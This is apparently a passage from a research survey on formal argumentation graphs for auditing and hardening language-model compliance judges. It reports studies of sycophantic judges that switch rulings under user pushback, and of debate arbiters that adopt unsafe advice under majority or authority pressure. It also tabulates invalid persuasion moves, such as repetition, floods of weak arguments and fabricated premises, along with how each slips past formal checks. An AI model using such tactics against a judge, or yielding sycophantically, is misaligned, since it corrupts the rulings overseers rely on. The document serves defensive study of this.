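Some of the benefit of formalising a policy comes from writing it more clearly. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested contract review by giving a model either the raw policy or the policy with a tightened version of the rule. The tightened rule raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, with the model still making the final decision. An experiment that compares a formal system with a model reading the original policy would overstate the formal layer's benefit by including this gain.

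The middle level of SafePyramid, which adds exceptions and conditional requirements, would be a good place to run the missing test. Zhang and colleagues found that most models' errors there came mainly from exceptions. In their tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B identified the exact set of broken rules in 2.0% of cases when it read the whole policy, but in 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant text already organised.

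A researcher could have one model decide whether each rule's conditions are met. A program that computes the grounded extension and a second model would then each receive those decisions and the links between the rules, so any difference in their accuracy would come from how they combined the rules. The test could detect a large gain but perhaps not a gain of one or two percentage points, because language models wrote and labelled the cases, and the experts who reviewed a sample agreed with just over 90% of them.

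## What the record lets an auditor check

A formal layer that adds little accuracy could still be worth having if it makes rulings easier to audit. If the hospital's system rules that the disclosure does not comply and the researcher complains, the reviewer will want to know which rule the system applied, what objection the defender raised and why it failed, what would have changed the ruling, and who can correct it. The table compares the answers the reviewer could get from the patient-records graph with those from a transcript of the same dispute, judged by a model that reads the debate and explains its verdict.

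| Question | Graph | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule? | Rule 1, through argument A | The rule the judge cites, though something else may have decided the case |
| Which objection? | B, the ethics approval | B, among everything else the defender tried |
| Why did it fail? | C defeats B, and nothing attacks C | The judge's stated reason, which may not be the real one |
| What would have changed the ruling? | An approval less than a year old, which would remove C | Unknown until someone edits the case and runs the judge again, preferably several times |
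| Who can correct it? | Whoever is responsible for the faulty part, if the record lists sources | Someone can reopen the whole case, but there is no single part to change |

An auditor can't answer the last question from the arrows alone. The ethics board can correct the date of the approval, the hospital can change Rule 3, and a policy officer can check whether the model was right that C attacks B. To let the auditor send a complaint to the right person, the record must give a source for every part. That is hard to achieve in practice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an auditor can trace every requirement that ArgRE accepted back to the goal behind it, but on average fewer than half of the traces were complete.

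The transcript may also contain things the graph lacks. If the researcher mentioned a renewal and the model that built the graph missed it, an auditor who saw only the graph would have no reason to suspect an error. The hospital should therefore keep both the transcript and the graph, with links between them.

### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues argue that a graph of scored arguments faithfully explains the ruling, just as the rules in a decision tree explain the tree's output. This is true of the calculation, because anyone can recompute the ruling from the arguments, the attacks and the scores.

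But a language model produced those arguments and scores, and the graph doesn't show why. Suppose two researchers have equally good and current approvals, but the model gives argument B a base score of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other because it recognizes only one of their universities. If K and A both keep their base scores of 0.8, K finishes at 0.74 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, so the second researcher is refused. Both graphs record their calculations accurately, but neither graph includes the universities. An auditor would have to swap the universities and run the model again to find the bias, the same test they would use for a judge that writes free text.

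Free-text reasons have the same problem and are harder to check. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistent and irrelevant responses when models explained their views on whether a text was toxic.

Supporters of the graph can reply that an auditor can check an argument without knowing why the model wrote it, just as a reader can verify a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. For example, an auditor can compare argument C with the date on the letter. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application built for this purpose, in which people can inspect an ArgLLM's graph and contest its mistakes. The reply is convincing for the arguments in the graph but weaker for the ones the model left out. A complete proof contains everything its conclusion needs, while a ruling can be wrong because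 of an exception that nobody wrote down. A person can add the missing argument only if they know the policy well enough to notice that it is missing.

### What happens when someone changes a part

Telling a language model that it made a mistake may or may not change its answer in the right direction. Freedman and colleagues prove that ArgLLMs are more predictable. They call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd. In the hospital's graph, B is pro because it attacks A, which attacks K, while A and C are con. DF-QuAD then has two properties:

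- Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases it.
- Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never increases it.

Both assume everything else stays the same. If an auditor lowers C's base score from 0.7 to 0.35, K rises from 0.33 to 0.53 and the disclosure complies.

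The proof also assumes that the graph is a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim. Real evidence often has more than one path. The ethics board's letter supports B, because it shows that the researcher has approval, but it also supports C, because it gives the date. Raising confidence in the letter pushes K both up and down, and the properties don't determine which effect is larger. A designer could make the graph a tree by entering the letter twice, but then an auditor who corrected one copy would have to remember to correct the other.

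The word "never" also allows a correction to have no effect. If another argument defeats A completely, for example because the patients consented to the disclosure, changing the score of B or C has no effect on K. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that a change will have "a measurable effect on the output", but for DF-QuAD they prove only that the change won't have the opposite effect. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of the property, in which the strength does change.

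These properties don't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. In the paper's example, an ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false, and lowering the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the label. Someone could lower the score of a sound argument just as easily. The hospital should record who made each change and why, especially if its cases share arguments, as they do in the system Dejl and colleagues built, where one change affects every later case.

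A person may also know what the result should be but not what to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the change automatically. Each attack and support has a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument behind it. The program changes each weight slightly, measures how much the claim's strength moves, and then adjusts all the weights to bring that strength closer to the target. It repeats this until the strength is within 0.01 of the target or it has run 1,000 rounds.

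They also prove which target strengths are possible in a graph without cycles. The claim is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. A similar setting gives the minimum, and the program can in principle reach any strength in between. In the hospital's graph, K could have any strength from 0.16 to 0.80.

So adjusting the weights can always produce either ruling, and the easiest adjustment may make no sense. At the start, K is most sensitive to the weight of A's attack on it, followed by the weight of C's attack on B. Lowering the first to 0.75 and the second to 0.8 brings K to 0.51, which is enough for the disclosure to comply. Yin and colleagues interpret a weight as an argument's relevance, so the first change treats Rule 1 as only three-quarters relevant to whether the assistant broke Rule 1. The sensitivities still show an auditor which links to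 check first.

In the first experiment, the program reached its target in every graph, in under 1.5 seconds on average. The graphs were random, with 10 to 100 arguments each, and each target was halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths. This shows that the search works, but random graphs have no content, so nobody could judge whether the changes were reasonable.

### Removing an argument and recomputing

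*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test, in which the system removes the link from one argument to the next, cutting off that whole line of reasoning, and recalculates the result. The table applies this test to the hospital's graph, using both Dung's semantics and DF-QuAD.

| Link removed | Arguments that stand | Strength of K | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C, A | 0.33 | Does not comply |
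| C's attack on B | C, B, K | 0.74 | Complies |
| B's attack on A | C, A | 0.16 | Does not comply |
| A's attack on K | C, A, K | 0.80 | Complies |

The ruling depends on A and C, but not on B. This is more precise than a judge's statement that it "considered" the approval.

An auditor who removes one link at a time can miss arguments that matter together. If a second document also showed that the approval had lapsed, removing either one alone would not change the ruling. Jin and colleagues say that a decision no single removal can reverse may be considered robust. That is reasonable, but the unchanged ruling doesn't show that neither document mattered.

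In ARGORA, several copies of a language model act as experts and propose answers to a question. The experts support or attack the answers, review one another's reasons and reply to criticism. A coordinating model scores every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three scores is the argument's base score. The DF-QuAD algorithm then computes the strength of each proposed answer, and ARGORA selects the strongest.

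Jin and colleagues compared this with a majority vote among as many separate answers as there were experts. They tested GPT-4o mini on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, medicine, science and puzzles, and GPT-5-mini on the five hardest sets. The table shows the pooled results.

| | GPT-4o mini, three experts | GPT-5-mini, five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,454 | 1,454 |
| Majority vote | 66.8% | 72.2% |
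| Answer with the highest base score | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| Answer with the highest final strength | 69.1% | 72.2% |

Comparing the last two rows is the fairest way to measure the calculation's effect, because both use the same proposed answers. With GPT-4o mini, DF-QuAD corrected 84 wrong answers and changed 56 right answers to wrong ones. With GPT-5-mini, it corrected 75 and made 52 wrong. The benefit is real but small, and with GPT-5-mini the complete system did no better than voting, although it made many more model calls.

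### When a judge overrules the calculation

ARGORA also has a rule that can replace the computed answer. The coordinating model, acting as judge, reads a compressed transcript, without the graph or its scores, and gives its confidence in each answer. If the judge's preferred answer differs from the graph's, the program looks for a single link whose removal would change the graph's answer to match. Among such links, it favours one that brings the graph's scores close to the judge's while changing the other strengths little. The program makes the change only if the judge's confidence in its answer is at least as high as the graph's confidence in its own.

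In the hospital case, the defender's remark that the board would surely renew the approval might persuade the judge that the disclosure complies. The program could then remove C's attack on B, so that B stands and K has a strength of 0.74, as if the approval had never lapsed. It would have removed the attack to match the judge's decision, even though nobody had found anything wrong with C, so the edited graph would be a justification written after the decision.

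Jin and colleagues' ARGORA generates a report that includes the original graph, the judge's scores, whether an override took place, and which link it removed. An auditor who reads the whole report can see what happened. But the reason for an overridden ruling is still the judge's opinion, which the graph doesn't explain. The judge also isn't very independent, because the same model assigned the base scores.

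The override also did little for accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, it corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong. Without the confidence requirement, it would have corrected 11 and made 19 wrong. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy fell slightly on two sets of questions, rose on one and stayed the same on the others. A compliance system would do better to keep the computed ruling, record that the judge disagreed, and ask a person to decide.

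### Repairing the record after new evidence

*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) converts a model's explanation of its own answer into a Dung graph and checks it under grounded and preferred semantics. If new evidence makes the explanation inconsistent, the method finds a minimal set of edits to the graph that restores the arguments' desired status. An auditor can review a short list of edits much faster than a new explanation.

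Suppose the ethics board sends proof that it renewed the researcher's approval two months ago. The obvious repair is to add the renewal as an argument that attacks C. This makes B and K acceptable, so the disclosure complies. But a program that only had to make K acceptable could instead delete A's attack on K. That edit is just as small, but it amounts to ignoring Rule 1. The penalty for changing a policy rule should therefore be much larger than the penalty for updating a fact.

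Someone also has to choose the desired status. If the hospital insisted on its original ruling, the smallest repair would be to drop the renewal's attack on C, which would make the record consistent again only by disregarding the new evidence. The evidence should determine the ruling before anyone repairs the explanation. Making an explanation consistent also doesn't make it faithful if the model's stated reasons were never its real ones.

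### Legal duties to explain

European law gives some people a right to more than a bare decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that computational argumentation suits these duties better than other kinds of explanation, because legal reasoning is itself defeasible and open to challenge. They discuss three:

| Provision | What it requires |
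|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Organisations must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can ask for human intervention and challenge an automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People can get a clear and meaningful explanation of certain consequential decisions by high-risk systems |

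Many safety rulings probably fall outside these provisions because a chatbot's refusal seldom has a legal or similarly significant effect, though closing someone's account or rejecting a benefits claim might.

Where a duty does apply, the graph makes it easy to write a useful explanation. The researcher could receive one sentence saying that the hospital refused because the approval is fourteen months old, and that a current approval would change the decision. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and argument C provides that reason. The researcher can also challenge it by producing a newer letter. Sending the whole graph would probably make the explanation harder to understand, and an explanation is meaningful only if the person can understand it.

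The paper's main example shows what an argument graph might miss. Dutch tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A formal system could have recorded the argument that officials should investigate a family because it had a high risk score. That argument would be easy to read and trace, but the discrimination would be hidden in the score. A full explanation would have to include how the algorithm produced the score.

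### Do people find more errors with a graph?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an auditor would notice if the reasons in the record were wrong. Freedman and colleagues planned studies with people, and Jin and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their explanations improve understanding or trust. ARGORA's qualitative test used a single invented report of a ransomware attack. The system correctly identified the report as fake and listed four suspicious features, such as a web address containing the victim's name, while two larger models judged it real. This shows that the record can contain useful reasons, but it did not test whether an auditor would notice wrong ones. The raters who preferred ArgRE's justifications scored their quality but did not look for planted mistakes.

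A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take a few hundred rulings under a short policy and introduce known errors into some of them, such as a missing exception, an attack on the wrong argument or a false date. They could then give auditors the policy and the case file, along with the graph, the transcript or both, and record the errors found, the false alarms and the time spent. Graphs would probably help most with finding attacks on the wrong argument. They could make missing exceptions harder to catch, because a tidy diagram with no visible gap may discourage an auditor from rereading the policy.

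## Resistance to persuasive but invalid moves

A judge should change its ruling in response to good arguments but not bad ones. In the hospital case, a letter showing that the ethics board renewed the approval two months ago should reverse the ruling, but praise for the researcher's reputation should not. A judge that ignores every argument will resist the bad ones, but it will also ignore the letter. A test of resistance therefore needs good arguments as well as bad ones.

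### How much the advocate matters

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much a model's decision in a legal dispute depends on who argues it. The study used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty model judges (some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning) read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the advocate made no difference.

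Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. Large commercial models were steadier judges than most, with the better advocate winning about 66% to 79% of the time in those pairings.

These results aren't necessarily errors, because the cases have no agreed answer and a better advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. To test how much content mattered, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave one a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but only 51% to 68% of the time. Legal content therefore has some effect, though the study doesn't measure how much of the rest is style. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of the arguments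 agreed on only 100, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models consistently did.

A low persuadability score can also be misleading as a sign of independence. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they gave each judge a single argument against the answer it had reached alone, GPT-5-nano switched 82% of the time and Gemini, with its larger reasoning budget, 7%. GPT-5-nano apparently couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better, so an advocate's skill had little effect on its decisions.

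Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its decision 11% of the time when it read only the opposing argument. When the same argument came as a user's reply to Claude's earlier decision, the model switched 55% of the time, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. A compliance system should therefore not let the losing side argue against a draft ruling in the conversation that produced it.

Resistance also depends on which model writes the fallacious arguments. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) describes a benchmark of such arguments, most of which DeepSeek-R1 wrote. All three models in the comparison resisted them much better when the older GPT-4 wrote them instead, so a judge that resists fallacious arguments from one generation of models may still be persuaded by those from the next.

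Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, a model had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, fallacious, or designed to make an early impression stick. This shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. No single technique had a significant effect, and the researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge.

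Speaking order made a bigger difference. People named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Only 30% could say which side had used the manipulative style. Those who could were less likely to agree with that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else). Sending hard cases to a person therefore doesn't remove the problem, although warning that person about particular tricks might help.

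### Majorities, titles and confident speakers

*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests social pressure directly. Its benchmark, SafeConflict-Bias, has 100 cases, each pairing a question with a fixed set of documents that give both safe and unsafe advice. In one case, a database administrator needs to support old software. The official standard requires a modern encryption protocol, while a forum post recommends falling back to SSL 3.0, which has a known flaw. Five agents each receive some of the documents and argue in three phases, and then an arbiter reads the debate and decides.

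Each case has seven versions that use the same question and documents and differ only in social setting. The table shows how often DeepSeek's chat model adopted the unsafe advice.

| Social setting | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status and calibrated language | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent backs the unsafe advice | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| A majority backs it | 68% | 100% | 2% |
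| An agent with a senior title backs it | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| An agent with a senior title opposes it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its backers sound certain and its opponents hedge | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Both sides use calibrated language | 0% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B also reached 100% in their worst settings, and Qwen-plus reached 87%. When given the documents without a debate, the DeepSeek model never adopted the unsafe advice.

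The pressure in these debates was heavy-handed. In the setting with a senior title, the other agents had instructions to defer to the senior one, so the arbiter read a debate in which the safe side was instructed to give way. An attacker who controlled several agents could arrange something similar, but the rates are little evidence of how often it would happen by accident. They also vary with the set-up. In a supplementary test with one, two and three rounds of debate, adoption under an unsafe majority was 91%, 90% and 23%, respectively. The last figure is low only because 76% of the arbiter's answers were unreadable.

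The remedy has the arbiter read the documents and commit to a decision before it sees the debate. The system then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript. The arbiter reads what is left and may change its decision only if the debate supplies evidence that justifies doing so. This cut unsafe adoption to 2% or less with all four models.

None of these steps builds an argument graph or uses an argumentation semantics to calculate which arguments stand; a language model still reads the debate and decides. The remedy adds only two model calls per debate, so a formal layer would have to outperform it to be worth adding.

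Mao and colleagues also removed the steps one at a time. Without the early decision, the rate of unsafe adoption under a majority was 16%, compared with 5% for the full method in that test. Without masking, it was 4%, so masking added no measurable benefit once the arbiter had committed to a decision. But 16% is far below 100%, so masking and the demand for evidence substantially reduce unsafe adoption even without the early decision. Enforcing the early decision more strictly brought the rate to 0%.

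That last result reveals a gap in the benchmark. The arbiter gets the safe answer from the documents alone, so it can score perfectly by ignoring the debate. No case tests whether a debater can correct an arbiter that misread the documents. Suppose the hospital's arbiter overlooked Rule 3 and committed to "complies". The reviewer would then make argument C, that the approval has lapsed under Rule 3. The remedy requires evidence that the arbiter had not considered, so the arbiter might reject C because Rule 3 was already in the documents.

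Another reason for doubt is that the arbiter may have seen the documents' labels. The paper's example is "e0916-safe", and labels like that would have revealed which advice to follow.

### Reasoning through legal doctrine

Human judges have to justify their decisions in terms of established law, which is meant to limit the influence of their own views and of clever lawyers. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tested whether the same requirement guides language models, using 13 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly and seven model set-ups. Each model read a short summary of the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation, and wrote a justification.

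| What the model received besides the facts | Accuracy compared with the facts alone (73%) |
|---|---|
| An outline of the legal test and its questions | +2 points |
| Relevant passages from the court's guide to its case law | +7 |
| Parts of a graph linking legal concepts, questions and precedents | +14 |
| Both the passages and the graph | +17 |
| Both, merged into a plan for analysing the case | +23 |

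The outline's effect was not statistically significant, and it didn't improve the quality of the reasoning. All the other gains were significant. Giving a model the relevant law therefore helped considerably more than telling it to follow the doctrine, which did very little, but the law didn't help in every case. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got 11 of the 13 cases right from the facts alone and only 7 with the retrieved passages.

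Thirteen cases on a single right are a narrow basis for conclusions, and memorization could explain some of the accuracy. Only two of the models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had training data that ended before the first decision. GPT-5, whose training data may include some of the decisions, also wrote the merged plans that every model received. Its instructions ruled out predictions, but it could have emphasized questions it had memorized as decisive.

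Engel and colleagues' experiment doesn't test manipulation. They cite the risk that parties will slant their submissions as a reason for the study, but every model read a neutral summary prepared by the court's staff. They also measured only agreement with the court, not ideological bias. To test manipulation, they could ask an advocate for each side to rewrite the summary, then check whether the legal material narrows the gap between the resulting decisions.

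### Seven invalid moves

The hospital's defender has at least seven invalid ways to argue that the disclosure complies. The table shows how the three kinds of formal layer handle these arguments, and where the arguments can still influence the result.

| Move | Attack graph | Numerical strengths | Dialogue protocol | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating B after C has defeated it | Blocked if copies count as one argument | Not blocked | Blocked if each statement gets one reply | A reworded copy that C is not recorded as attacking |
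| Claiming authority | Blocked | Depends on the scoring | Open to critical questions | Base scores, priorities between sources |
| Confident wording | Blocked | Depends on the scoring | Mostly blocked | Base scores |
| Irrelevance | Blocked if no attack is recorded | Reduced if relevance has its own score | Blocked | Attack labels |
| Relying on a point already answered | Blocked | Weakened | Blocked | A missing reply |
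| A flood of weak arguments | Blocked if none counts as an attack | Not blocked | Slowed by a limit on moves | Attack labels, missing replies |
| A fabricated premise | Not blocked | Not blocked | Open to challenge | The premise itself |

**Repetition.** In Dung's theory, C defeats B completely, and it defeats any number of copies of B if the graph records its attack on each one. Under DF-QuAD, a defeated argument usually keeps some strength. With the base scores used earlier (0.8 for K and A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for C), B keeps 0.27 after C's attack, and K finishes at 0.33. If the defender makes argument B twice and the system enters both copies, K rises to 0.46. With three copies, K reaches 0.55, enough for the system to find that the disclosure complies, even though C attacks all three. A program can easily merge identical copies, but a language model is needed to recognise reworded ones.

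An attack graph gives no weight to a person's title. If the defender adds that the chief physician approves of the disclosure, this attacks nothing unless the policy gives the chief physician a say. A system that scores sources for trustworthiness could still let the title affect the result. Removing every title, as Mao and colleagues' masking does, goes too far, because some sources are better than others. For example, the ethics board's word about its own approval should count for more than the researcher's. It would be better to hide the status of the people arguing and keep the source of each piece of evidence.

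Confident wording can't change a finished attack graph, but it can easily affect an argument's base score. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) proposes basing scores partly on the probability a language model assigns to an argument's text, given the debate so far. Models usually assign higher probability to repeated text, so this could reward repetition as well as fluent phrasing.

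Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* weights clauses by sentence structure. In a sentence with "although", the main clause gets a weight of 0.75 and the "although" clause 0.25. "The approval is valid, although it is fourteen months old" would therefore favour the defender, while "The approval is fourteen months old, although it was valid" would favour the reviewer. These weights improved the detection of false answers on two of three tests, but a compliance system should avoid them because the parties choose their own wording.

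**Irrelevance.** Praise for the researcher doesn't support a premise or attack an argument, so it has no effect on a correct graph. A protocol can reject it outright if a model has classified it correctly. But a single wrong attack label can let an irrelevant statement reverse the ruling, as the remark about renewal showed.

An attack graph works best against points that have already been answered, because it doesn't matter who spoke last or how long ago the answer appeared. The danger is that the answer disappears from the record. In Mao and colleagues' debates, the agents with safe evidence stated the necessary warnings early and then gave way under pressure. With an unsafe majority, the arbiter ignored the warnings in 98% of cases. A graph built from the whole transcript could have kept them.

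A dialogue protocol might not resist persuasive but invalid moves, because it treats a retraction as final whatever caused it. If a reviewer at a hospital withdraws an argument out of deference to a senior colleague, the program will correctly record that the defender is winning under the protocol's rules. The hospital could prevent this by keeping every argument in the graph unless someone gives a reason against it.

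Under DF-QuAD, many weak arguments can add up to strong support. Suppose the defender offers ten reasons for K, such as the value of the study and the researcher's careful habits, and each gets a strength of only 0.2. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.89. The table shows the effect on K in the full hospital graph, where A has a final strength of 0.58.

| Weak supporters | Combined strength | K, starting at 0.5 | K, starting at 0.8 |
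|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.503 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Four weak reasons are enough to reverse the ruling if K starts at 0.5, or two if it starts at 0.8. The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) is vulnerable to this move because it allows any number of supporters and attackers. ArgLLMs are not, because each argument has at most one supporter and one attacker, as Dejl and colleagues note. Carneades avoids the problem by comparing the strongest argument on each side, so ten reasons at 0.2 count for no more than one. The drawback is that it gives no extra weight to agreement among independent witnesses.

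An attack graph ignores the ten reasons if they attack nothing, but the defender can instead present each of them as an attack on A. Suppose the model that labels attacks accepts 5% of invalid ones by mistake, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A single unanswered attack defeats A completely, so the defender doesn't need the weak arguments to add up, as they can with numerical strengths.

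Model judges that read the arguments directly differ in how they respond to the number of arguments. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the side with more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro.

If the defender fabricates a premise, such as a renewal last month, every semantics will treat it like a real one. A protocol lets the reviewer ask for the letter, and if the defender has the burden of proof, they lose the point by failing to produce it. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this move because they restricted fabrication. Suttle and Lillis told their advocates to stay faithful to the facts, Liu and colleagues barred their debaters from inventing evidence, and Mao and colleagues fixed the documents in advance.

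### Separating semantics from masking

Turning a debate into a graph also removes names, titles and tone. A hybrid system that resisted confident speakers might therefore owe its success entirely to this masking, and the calculation might contribute nothing. An experiment could separate the two by deciding the same debates in four ways:

| What makes the ruling | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A language model | The full debate |
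| The same model | The debate without names, titles or expressions of certainty |
| The same model | A neutral list of the arguments and attacks |
| A program that computes the grounded extension | The same list |

The difference between the last two rows would measure the effect of the semantics, because only the method of evaluation changes. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of masking. The researchers should also record the model's ruling before it reads any debate and compare that ruling with the result from the semantics.

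Each case would need three versions: one with no extra move, one with an invalid move, and one with a valid move that should change the ruling, such as a genuine letter of renewal. The researchers would count how often each kind of move changed the ruling. They should also list the arguments twice, once from the full debate and once from the masked one. If the lists differ, the speakers' status or tone has influenced the labels.

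The study would have to be fairly large. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 2% rate takes about 600 cases per method if each method gets different cases, and SafeConflict-Bias has 100. Fewer than 600 would be enough if all four methods were tested on the same cases.

The closest existing comparison comes from cybersecurity. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) describes a system that reads reports of cyberattacks and identifies which techniques from a standard catalogue the attackers used. Several models propose techniques. When they disagree about one, they write arguments for and against it, and the system uses DF-QuAD to decide whether to accept it. Jin and Shin manipulated the reports, for example by mixing in passages about unrelated attacks. Under these manipulations, ARBITRA lost about half as much precision as leading models working alone did.

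Jin and Shin also replaced the graph with a single call to a model that checked each disputed technique. This lowered the F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed techniques, by up to 15 points. The drop may not come from losing DF-QuAD, because the graph also draws on arguments from several models rather than one model's check.
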